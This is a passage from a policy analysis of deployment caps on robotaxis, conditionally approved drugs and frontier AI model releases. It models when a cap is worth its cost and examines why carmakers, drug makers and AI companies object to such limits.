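Real caps also lack the fee. The quota of 500 is twice what the regulator would choose alone, because the fee makes the extra risk worth accepting. If the regulator cared little about the money, the quota would fall towards 250. The assumption that deployment is irreversible suits published AI weights better than robotaxis, which a regulator can order off the road.

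### Learning from time and learning from use

A cap intended as an experiment makes sense only if use produces evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it doesn't. In their model, a new technology that can spread through every sector of the economy may lead to a disaster, and society learns over time whether it will, however few sectors use it. They argue that people can recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption.

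If a disaster happens, some sectors won't be able to switch back to the old technology. A disaster also does more damage when the technology is more capable. Each sector should therefore wait until the gain from adopting exceeds the expected loss, and the least dangerous sectors should adopt first.

In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous at the start, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back to the old one, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, reaching every sector in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

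If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies less adoption if the damage from a disaster in each sector exceeds the technology's output there, because it makes a disaster more damaging and makes the long-run benefits so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies more adoption.

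In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator can improve on this by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and barring the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman don't model the possibility that early use produces information, which they name as a subject for future work.

In Gans (2024), faster adoption can be the better policy if people learn about the harms of AI by using it and can stop using it, according to a summary by Guerreiro and colleagues. Their own model also includes learning from use, but the regulator limits the number of users in the first period. In the second period, it either approves the product for everyone or withdraws it.

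They also give a formula for the size of the test. Let N be the number of potential users and K the number of testers that would settle the question for certain. With fewer testers, n, the chance of an answer is (n/K)^a, where a is below 1. Let Λ be the expected gain per person from a well-informed decision later, divided by the expected net harm per tester now, with an adjustment for how much the future counts. The best cap is:

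K × (aΛN/K)^(1/(1 − a))

Suppose there are ten million potential users, 100,000 testers would settle the question, and a is 0.5. If Λ is 0.01, meaning the gain per person is a hundredth of the harm per tester, the cap should be 25,000, which gives a 50% chance of an answer. The test is worthwhile because so many people could benefit. If the expected harm per tester doubles, the cap falls by three-quarters, to 6,250.

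If release is reversible, the formula always allows at least a small test, because each of the first few testers provides more information than each later one. This is plausible for common problems, but less so for rare harms. When a harm affects one user in a million, the hundredth tester is about as informative as the first, and a test of any size may do more harm than it is worth. If release is irreversible, the formula allows no test, and the regulator has to approve or forbid the product at the outset.

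| Model | Can society reverse deployment? | Source of evidence | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | No | Development, which teaches the developer more than the regulator | Fixed fee and a quota that moves with the regulator's belief |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Only in some sectors | Time without a disaster | Slow adoption that later accelerates |
| Gans | Yes | Use | Adoption can be faster |
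| Guerreiro and colleagues | Yes | A test on a limited number of users | A cap, then full release or withdrawal |

The right assumption depends on the harm. Robotaxi crashes and vaccine injuries come to light mostly through use. A developer can learn a good deal about AI misuse from what people do with other companies' models, so waiting has some value even if nobody uses the new one. None of these models of caps can be used to calculate a number for an actual product, because nobody knows the inputs well enough. They are more useful for checking whether a proposed cap fits the reasons given for it.

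### The cost of delay

A cap on a product that is already safer than what it replaces leads to more deaths. Suppose a company could run 90,000 robotaxis but the cap holds it to 2,500. If each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year, the other 87,500 would drive about 4.4 billion miles a year, over which human drivers would cause 48 deaths. If the robotaxis are 20% safer than human drivers, the cap causes about ten additional deaths a year. If they are 80% safer, it causes about 38, and if they are twice as deadly, it prevents 48.

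Suppose the regulator thinks the vehicles are either 20% safer or twice as deadly. Counting only one year's deaths, it should keep the cap if it thinks the probability of the bad outcome is above one in six. If the good outcome is that the vehicles are 80% safer, the threshold rises to 44%. A good safety record lowers the probability of the bad outcome, so the same cap becomes harder to defend each year.

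The long-run loss of life could be far larger. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that compares yearly road deaths with and without automated vehicles. Users set assumptions such as how fast people adopt the vehicles, how much they drive and how quickly the vehicles improve. *The Enemy of Good*, also by Kalra and Groves, applies the model to 500 scenarios. Introducing the vehicles early saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

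In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80% of miles driven. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. Those cars account for 80% of miles driven after 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

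The difference of 520,000 lives comes from a 20-year ban, so it overstates how many lives would be lost under a temporary cap. Spread evenly, it is 26,000 lives per year of delay. This is far more than the ten to 38 lives calculated above, because most of the loss comes decades later, when automated cars would be doing most of the country's driving. A one-year cap would lead to that many deaths only if it delayed all later adoption by a year. If the company spends the year building factories it needs anyway, the loss will be much smaller.

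The cap could also slow improvement, since Kalra and Groves expect the cars' safety to improve faster the more they drive. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that cars slightly worse than human drivers could save lives overall if early use improved them quickly enough. By that reasoning, a regulator should sometimes accept extra deaths now because it forecasts fewer deaths later, which is a lot to ask of people who did not choose to share the road with the cars.

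Both RAND publications also give the main counterargument, that an early failure could set back adoption. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and thought the technology should be introduced when it is somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. If such a backlash would delay adoption by five years, a cap that delays adoption by one year is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the backlash by more than 20 percentage points.

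The evidence on backlash is mixed. The US withdrawal of the RotaShield vaccine made some developing countries reluctant to test it, but Waymo kept growing after Cruise's 2023 crash. The public and regulators may be better at telling one company's product from another's than warnings of backlash imply.

The argument that delay causes harm also depends on knowing that the product is safer. "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety," Kalra said in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. The model also left out the possibility of terrorists hacking the cars. Kalra's husband was president of a robotics start-up and had worked on Google's driverless cars, though RAND states that neither he nor the companies influenced the research.

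Waymo's results have since shown a safety benefit for injuries, but have not shown one for deaths. A surgeon quoted by Schneier in *AI vs. Human Drivers* argues that driverless cars should expand rapidly for the same reason that medical researchers end a trial early when a treatment is working overwhelmingly well. That is a good reason not to cap Waymo's fleet at a few thousand, but it gives little support for lifting the cap on a company whose vehicles have barely driven.

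### Rules for lifting a cap

The simplest rule lifts the cap on a fixed date, as the 2017 House bill on driverless cars would have done in steps. This fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence comes with time, but a company can exploit the rule by doing very little until the date arrives. If Zoox kept its 105 vehicles for two years, they would drive 10.5 million miles. The cap would then rise even though the upper bound on their death rate, if they caused no deaths, would still be about 26 times the human rate.

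An exposure milestone, such as 125 million miles, prevents a company from simply waiting for the cap to lift. But the company can accumulate easy miles by sending empty cars around quiet streets at night, and an AI developer can do the same with simple, repetitive requests. To prevent this, the regulator can require a minimum amount of driving in rain, at high speed and in heavy traffic. It also needs to know the mileage, which public US crash reports leave out, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo note. The milestone also has to include a safety standard, or a fleet could qualify despite a poor safety record.

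Over 125 million miles, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes, so a regulator could lift the cap if a fleet of self-driving cars had 50 or fewer over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would pass less than 5% of the time, while one that was 50% safer would almost always pass. A fleet that was 20% safer would pass only about half the time, so the regulator should let a fleet that fails keep driving under the cap and test it again on a date set in advance. The second test should have a stricter threshold, because a second attempt gives an unsafe fleet another chance to pass by luck.

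Thresholds give companies a strong reason to improve their numbers without improving the product. A company near its 50th crash could keep its cars parked in bad weather, discourage passengers from reporting minor injuries, or argue that some crashes should not count. It could also push for its cars to be compared with the worst human drivers. To limit this, the regulator has to set the definitions and the baseline before deployment starts, and check the company's reports against police and hospital reports.

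Officials with discretion over a cap can consider problems that nobody thought to measure, such as robotaxis blocking fire engines. NHTSA has this discretion under its Operational Authorizations, because it can widen a service without a published threshold. But a company can exploit discretion by lobbying, showing officials only its best data, or growing so large in a city that refusing an increase becomes unpopular. Weitzman noted in a footnote that an agency that sets prices may be more flexible than a legislature that sets quantities, but also more likely to give in to special interests. An agency that can raise a cap whenever it likes faces the same danger.

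A regulator with complete discretion may also err by keeping a cap long after the evidence has stopped supporting it. If the regulator lifts the cap and someone dies, everyone will know whose decision it was, but nobody can name the people whom an earlier decision would have saved.

A combination of rules is harder to game than any one rule. For robotaxis, the regulator could require 125 million miles, with a minimum in each important condition, and no more than 50 injury crashes. If the fleet met both requirements, the cap would rise automatically after 60 days unless the regulator published a specific safety reason to refuse. Officials could still act on an unexpected fault, but they would have to name it, so the company would know what to fix.

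## Why companies resist caps

Carmakers' main complaint about the federal cap is that 2,500 vehicles a year is too few to build a business on. In *Written Testimony of John Bozzella*, Bozzella (2025) told a House subcommittee that the number was "far too low to support meaningful commercial deployment". He heads the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members make nearly all the vehicles sold in the United States. The group wanted Congress to raise the cap 40-fold, to 100,000 exempt vehicles per manufacturer per year, extend exemptions to at least five years and require NHTSA to decide on each application within a year.

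The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Zoox and General Motors, has asked for ways around the cap instead of a higher number. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026), its chief executive urged a Senate committee to make clear that rules about manual controls do not apply to vehicles not designed for a human driver. Such vehicles would then need fewer exemptions, or none. Farrah also asked that companies be allowed to run commercial services under an existing exception for test vehicles, which has no numerical limit. In earlier testimony, also titled *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2025), Farrah proposed a voluntary demonstration programme as "an enhanced pathway" for vehicles that need exemptions.

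Both groups warn that China could overtake the United States. Farrah testified in 2025 that the world's largest robotaxi fleet, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had about 1,700 vehicles. The US cap would have let a single manufacturer deploy more than that in one year, so it can't have kept American fleets small at the time. But companies plan factories years ahead, and a limit they have not reached can still discourage them from building one.

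Companies' other common request is for predictable rules. In *Written Testimony of Hilary Cain*, Cain (2026), also speaking for the Alliance, asked for national rules that would let companies sell automated vehicles "safely at scale". Cain argued that conflicting state and local rules raise costs because they stop manufacturers from deploying a technology nationwide.

### The case for keeping limits

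Brooks (2026), in *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce*, opposed raising the limit to 90,000. In January 2026, that proposal was in a separate House draft, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act. The draft would also have approved any application that NHTSA left undecided for a year, even if the manufacturer had not shown that its vehicle was as safe as a compliant one. Under such a rule, a company could benefit from a staff shortage at NHTSA.

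Brooks, who runs the consumer group named in the title, also objected that no federal standard covers how well the vehicles drive. The new SELF DRIVE Act would rely on a safety case, which Brooks called "a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves, grade themselves" and never have to hand in. A higher cap would put many more vehicles on the road before anyone outside the company had checked their driving. Brooks added that the people these vehicles might kill had not volunteered for the experiment. That argument is stronger for robotaxis than for medicines, which patients can refuse, because pedestrians can't choose which cars drive past them.

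Unions also raise safety concerns, along with concerns about jobs. In 2017 the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, lobbied successfully to keep heavy trucks out of the House bill on driverless vehicles. They later backed a California bill to require a trained person in every heavy driverless truck, which the governor vetoed in 2023. Unlike the D.C. bill, the California bill set a condition rather than a limit on numbers. Such a condition would probably cost companies more than a cap, since it removes most of the savings from automation however many trucks they run.

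Farrah's 2026 testimony cites a government-funded study that found automated trucking would add as many as 35,000 jobs a year, with no layoffs of existing drivers in most scenarios. The study covered long-haul trucking, so it is weak evidence about taxi drivers, whose work robotaxis replace directly.

### What drug makers object to

Since drug makers seldom face a cap, their objections concern deadlines for confirmatory trials and lower payment for drugs whose benefit remains unproven.

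PhRMA, the main US drug industry group, found FDA's draft guidance on when a confirmatory trial counts as underway too strict. PhRMA wanted FDA to consider only whether enrolment had begun, not whether the trial was likely to finish on time, according to Pink Sheet's *Confirmatory Trials*. It also wanted FDA to respond to trial plans within 60 days. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders ask FDA to consolidate accelerated approval guidances, clarify trial assessments*, reported that PhRMA was concerned a setback in a trial could unreasonably delay approval. In other comments, PhRMA argued that the law allows approval without a confirmatory study, according to RAPS's *FDA's accelerated approval guidance gets pushback*.

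Alexion, a maker of drugs for rare diseases, asked for flexibility because a company can work hard and still fail to find enough patients. Terumo's trouble enrolling HeartSheet patients in Japan suggests that this happens. The National Center for Health Research (2025), a consumer group, found the same guidance too vague. It suggested counting enrolment as started only once 25 patients, or 25% of the total if that is more, had been in treatment long enough to reveal problems.

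In *Addressing high prices of drugs covered under Medicare Part B* (2023), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, recommended limiting Medicare's payment for a conditionally approved drug if its confirmatory trial misses the deadline. The Hospitalist reported that PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, replied that FDA often extends deadlines when companies struggle to enrol patients, and that lower payment would hurt small and rural practices. The American Hospital Association, whose members buy the drugs, favored the idea.

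Medicare officials had proposed a similar experiment that February. Serebrov's *New US CMS drug payment model seen as ‘attack on accelerated approval’* (2023) quotes an executive of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization who called it "an attack on the accelerated approval pathway". Medicare later held off while it discussed with FDA whether FDA's new powers had already solved the problem, according to Citeline's *US Medicare Agency Reconsidering Proposed Accelerated Approval Payment Demo*. Makers of drugs for rare diseases had argued in 2021 that payment proposals of this kind would discourage investment, according to Global Genes' *Industry Group Respond to Proposals that Could Undermine Accelerated Approval* (2021).

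PhRMA and the biotechnology group objected even to FDA's proposal that labels mention the conditions for continued approval, because doctors and insurers might think the drugs had met a lower standard, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval Labeling Caveat Draws Industry Ire*.

### What OpenAI objected to

OpenAI agreed to the government's request for a limited preview of GPT-5.6, but wrote in its announcement that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Sam Altman told staff the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo that Axios quoted from The Information.

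In the same announcement, OpenAI defends releasing the model in phases, arguing that tests cannot capture every way people might use it. It therefore objected much more to the government choosing its customers indefinitely than to starting with a small release.

### Fixed costs and the Cruise Origin

Companies resist low caps partly because a cap leaves them fewer units over which to spread upfront costs. Suppose the tooling for a new vehicle costs $1 billion. At the present limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, a company could deploy 5,000 in two years, and the tooling would cost $200,000 per vehicle. At 90,000 a year, it could deploy 180,000, and the tooling would cost about $5,600 per vehicle. If each vehicle drives 250,000 miles in its life, the tooling adds 80 cents to the cost of each mile in the first case and about 2 cents in the second.

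That comparison exaggerates the effect of the cap, because a company expecting to build 5,000 vehicles would not buy $1 billion of tooling. Suppose it could spend $50 million on simpler tools and an extra $60,000 per vehicle on slower assembly. Tooling and extra assembly would then cost $70,000 per vehicle. The $1 billion tooling would be cheaper only above about 16,000 vehicles. A company can also convert a car it already builds for ordinary drivers, who then pay for most of the tooling.

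The company's expectations about the cap matter as much as the cap's current size. Suppose each vehicle earns $50,000 before the cost of tooling, and the company must commit the $1 billion for tooling now. If the cap stays, the company earns $250 million from vehicles and loses $750 million overall. If the cap rises in time for it to sell 180,000 vehicles, it earns $9 billion from them and gains $8 billion overall. The investment is worthwhile on average if the chance of an increase is above about 9%, so a company that is confident it can earn a higher cap should be willing to invest under a low one.

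In February 2022, General Motors applied for an exemption to deploy up to 2,500 Cruise Origins a year. The Origin was a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA had still not decided in July 2024, when GM shelved the vehicle indefinitely and took a charge of roughly $600 million. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told shareholders that having Cruise use the next Chevrolet Bolt instead would remove the regulatory uncertainty that came with the Origin's unusual design, and that each vehicle would cost much less.

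The Origin is weak evidence that the cap itself stops companies from building. Barra did not blame the 2,500-vehicle limit in her letter. The Bolt's lower cost per vehicle fits the fixed-cost argument, but the Bolt would probably have been cheaper even without a cap, because GM also planned to sell it to the public. GM knew about the limit when it applied for the exemption, so it must have thought a capped start was worthwhile. The wait for NHTSA seems to have mattered more, and a limit of 90,000 would not have shortened it. Cruise had also lost its California permits after the October 2023 crash, and GM was cutting its spending on robotaxis.

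An earlier case is just as hard to interpret. In 2020 NHTSA gave Nuro, a maker of small delivery robots, an exemption for up to 5,000 vehicles over two years, but Nuro built only a small fraction of that number. The cap may not have mattered because Nuro had other problems, or a limit of 5,000 may have made a proper factory pointless. Either explanation would account for a fleet far below the cap.

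### Revenue, rivals and learning

If companies resist caps because they lose sales, they should object most when they could sell more than the cap allows. The choices of Zoox and Tesla are both consistent with this. Zoox, whose fleet was far below the cap, asked for an exemption subject to the cap, while Tesla, which has plans for millions of cars, maintains that it needs no exemption.

Rivalry should make companies dislike caps on themselves but like caps on competitors. The federal cap applies to Zoox's vehicles but not to Waymo's current cars, so Waymo has a reason to defend it. But the testimony of their shared trade group shows no sign of this. The group wants to free vehicles like Zoox's from the rules on manual controls. Waymo may want to build such vehicles one day, and a trade group's public position can hide disagreements among its members.

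Timing probably matters more to AI companies than to carmakers. While one company's model is in a limited preview, its customers can buy a competitor's. A rule that applied the same waiting period to every model with similar abilities would reduce this disadvantage, but only among the companies it covers.

Companies may also want to deploy more units because they learn from use. If so, a small fleet that drives a great deal in varied conditions should satisfy them. In their testimony, the carmakers ask for more vehicles, not more miles per vehicle, although more vehicles would also bring more miles.

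Drug makers' behaviour fits the learning explanation badly. A company that mainly wanted to learn would finish enrolling patients in its trial before selling the drug widely. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives the example of Folotyn, a lymphoma drug that FDA approved in 2009 with no confirmatory trial underway. Doctors began using it routinely, which made patients harder to recruit for the trial, now expected to finish in 2030.

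### Information that helps competitors or hurts sales

A company that goes first also produces evidence that its competitors can use. NHTSA wants Zoox's monthly reports partly to help write a driving standard, which will benefit every later manufacturer without their having filed the reports. If this is what bothers companies, we would expect them to resist publication more than limits on numbers. In 2026 testimony that partly supports this prediction, Farrah endorsed a national database of incidents, but with "strict confidential business information protections" and a minimum level of damage before a crash counts. Brooks instead wanted a public record that includes incidents without a crash.

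Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe a rare case of a company sharing data from a failed trial. After its skin cream for a blistering disease failed, Amicus Therapeutics gave the trial data to Amryt Pharma, which was developing a rival cream. Amryt redesigned its own trial to focus on patients whose wounds healed slowly, and its product later won approval. Amicus had already given up on its own cream, so it had little to lose by helping a competitor.

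Companies may also fear what the evidence will show. Insurers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they suspected some drug makers of delaying results that would show a drug did not work. Drug makers acknowledged the incentive but defended most of the industry. By one estimate in the Kaltenboeck report, 17% of Medicare patients who took a conditionally approved cancer drug received one that later left the market. Trials are also more often late for drugs that had shown little benefit or raised safety concerns at approval.

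Deliberate delay would produce that pattern, but weak drugs may also be harder to test because doctors and patients are less interested in them. Some companies do act on bad results. In 2024, Pfizer withdrew Oxbryta, a sickle cell drug that cost about $93,000 a year, after later data linked it to more pain crises and a greater risk of death.

The payment proposal targets this incentive, and a short calculation shows how large the cut would have to be. Let f be the company's estimate of the chance that its trial will fail, and c the share by which payment falls after the deadline. If the trial would fail, a year's delay lets the company keep 1 − c of a year's sales that it would otherwise lose. If the trial would succeed, the delay costs it c of a year's sales. The average gain from delay, as a share of a year's sales, is:

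f(1 − c) − (1 − f)c = f − c

A company therefore gains from delay whenever the chance of failure is larger than the payment cut. A company that expects a 40% chance of failure would still gain from delay after a 25% cut, but not after a 50% cut. (This ignores production costs and any extra sales that good results would bring.) A payment cut works best on companies that expect good results. A company almost certain that its drug has failed would gain from delay unless payment fell nearly to zero, so FDA would still need the power to withdraw the drug.

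### Permanence and discretion

Temporary limits sometimes last. The vehicle limit dates from 1972, and repeated attempts to raise it have failed. If companies mainly fear permanence, we would expect them to accept a limit with a believable end date. OpenAI's behaviour fits this well. It accepted a preview it expected to last weeks, but complained about a "long-term default".

All three industries complain of uncertainty about officials' decisions. Bozzella called the exemption process "slow, opaque, and limited in scope", Barra cited regulatory uncertainty, PhRMA wanted answers within 60 days, and OpenAI wanted "a repeatable process" for future releases. GM's wait of more than two years shows the complaint has some basis.

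But companies do not dislike every kind of discretion. When a consumer group suggested a figure of 25 patients, which would have offered certainty because anyone can check whether a trial has reached it, the industry asked FDA to be flexible instead. Drug makers understandably want firm deadlines for the regulator and adjustable ones for themselves.

### Belief that the product saves lives

Some opponents of caps surely believe that caps lead to more deaths. Farrah's 2026 testimony reports 0.87 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco, compared with 8.04 for human drivers. At those rates, Waymo would have had about 26 injury crashes over the roughly 30 million miles it drove there, and human drivers would have had about 240 over the same distance. Anyone who accepts these figures has a good reason to want more such cars, whether or not they own shares in Waymo.

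People who don't sell cars also share this belief. Organisations of blind and disabled people signed a letter, published by the technology trade group CTA (2026), supporting the SELF DRIVE Act. However, the letter does not mention the cap, and these groups care about access to transport as well as safety.

Drug makers can make a similar case. Merck credits accelerated approval with bringing its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years earlier. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval gained 263,000 years of life for 911,000 patients, an average of about three and a half months each.

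A company will usually support a product it sells whether it is motivated by belief in the product or by profit, so its support shows little about its motives. The two motives can lead to different positions when the evidence turns bad or when a competitor sells the product. A company acting on belief should also welcome a rule that raises the cap once data show a benefit. Neither trade group proposed such a rule in its testimony, although both supported collecting more safety data.

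### What companies do when they have an alternative

Companies' choices are better evidence of their motives than their testimony is. If companies compare a cap with the alternatives, we would expect them to accept it when they otherwise couldn't sell anything, and to resist it when they think they could sell without limit.

| Product | Alternative to the limit | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
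| Zoox robotaxi, 2022 | Unlimited sale, if its own certification stood | Certified the vehicle itself |
| Zoox robotaxi, by 2026 | No paid service with this vehicle | Asked for the maximum of 2,500 a year |
| GM's Cruise Origin, 2022 | No sale | Asked for 2,500 a year |
| Tesla Cybercab, 2026 | Unlimited sale, if its own certification stands | Certified the vehicle itself |
| Drugs with accelerated approval | Further trials before any sale | Sought conditional approval; opposed stricter terms |
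| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Release against the government's wishes | Accepted a preview; opposed it as a default |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General release | Limited access by choice |

Zoox is the most useful case because the company and the vehicle stayed the same while the alternative to a capped exemption changed. Zoox first certified the vehicle itself, which would have allowed unlimited deployment, and sought a capped exemption only after NHTSA found that the vehicle apparently did not comply with federal standards. Tesla is now where Zoox was in 2022. If NHTSA rejects the Cybercab's certification before rewriting the standards, Tesla will probably apply for an exemption too, despite its plans for millions of cars.

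The pattern is evidence against the idea that companies reject caps on principle. It does little to show why they dislike caps, since a company would prefer 2,500 vehicles to none, and unlimited sales to 2,500, whether it cares about revenue, learning or saving lives.

### Anthropic's self-imposed limit

Anthropic is an exception. In April 2026 it chose to limit Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, although no law stopped it from selling to everyone. It expected competitors to catch up within a year, so it was giving up part of a short lead.

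Anthropic said that it wanted to give defenders time, and the sacrifice makes that easier to believe. But a limit can also protect a company from blame for a disaster, discourage harsher regulation or make a product look impressive. OpenAI's Sam Altman dismissed the approach as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report summarised by The Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site. Within days, OpenAI gave only a small group of vetted teams access to its own GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests.

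Anthropic responded differently to limits it chose and limits that others imposed. It roughly quadrupled its own limit within two months, but it disputed one of the White House's reasons for opposing a longer list and objected to the process behind the export controls. The government's restrictions also differed from Anthropic's in severity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who set them. Still, it suggests that companies mind a limit much less if they decide when it ends. Anthropic is an exception to the claim that companies always resist caps, but its behavior is consistent with the explanations based on permanence and officials' discretion.

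### Explanations the evidence can't separate

Revenue, learning and belief in the product are the hardest motives to tell apart, because each gives a company a reason to want more units. Zoox could provide a test if it ever reaches its limit. It should push to run its existing vehicles in new places and harder conditions if it mainly wants to learn, and ask for more vehicles where rides are most profitable if it mainly wants revenue.

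The Origin case does not show whether fixed costs or regulatory delay mattered more, since Barra cited both cost and uncertainty. Similarly, a late drug trial does not by itself show whether the company is hiding bad news or cannot find patients, though enrolment records could help. A company that opened many sites and approached many patients but recruited few has a better excuse than one that opened hardly any sites.

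Companies in all three industries object to slow or open-ended decisions, and at least one carmaker cited such uncertainty when it shelved a vehicle. A wish to learn does not easily explain why drug makers resist deadlines. There is no public case of a robotaxi company reaching the federal cap and having to stop.

### Changes that would meet each objection

A regulator can improve a cap without knowing a company's real reason for opposing it. It can offer a change that answers the company's stated objection and see whether the company still objects.

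| Objection | Change to the rule | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Publish later stages in advance, each conditional on safety results | The company still risks its investment if results are poor |
| Lost revenue | Let the company charge for its service under the cap | Any cap that restricts sales costs some revenue |
| Position against rivals | Apply the same limit to all products with similar risks | Foreign competitors may escape it |
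| Learning | Cap exposure, and allow more of it in conditions not yet tested | Harder conditions bring more risk |
| Free use of safety data | Publish event rates but keep design details confidential | Outsiders can check less |
| Permanence | End the cap on a set date unless the regulator gives reasons to extend it | A regulator short of staff may let it lapse too soon |
| Discretion | Set deadlines for decisions and thresholds for increases | Companies may aim at the threshold |
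| Unwelcome findings | Complete most trial enrolment before approval, and have outsiders track progress | Some patients wait longer |
| Lives lost to delay | Raise the cap automatically once data show a benefit | Deaths are too rare to show one quickly |

Longer exemptions would spread fixed costs over more vehicles without allowing more in any one year. At 2,500 a year, a five-year exemption would allow 12,500 vehicles, and the $1 billion of tooling would cost $80,000 per vehicle instead of $200,000. The fleet would be much larger by the end, so the regulator would need a safety review partway through.

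Deadlines for decisions are harder to design. Automatic approval after a year, as in the House draft, would put the public at risk when NHTSA is slow. Congress could instead require the agency to explain each delay publicly and to let the company run a small fleet in the meantime, if the company had already shown that its vehicle was as safe as a compliant one. Under such a rule, GM would have had some kind of answer about the Origin by early 2023, well before the Cruise crash.
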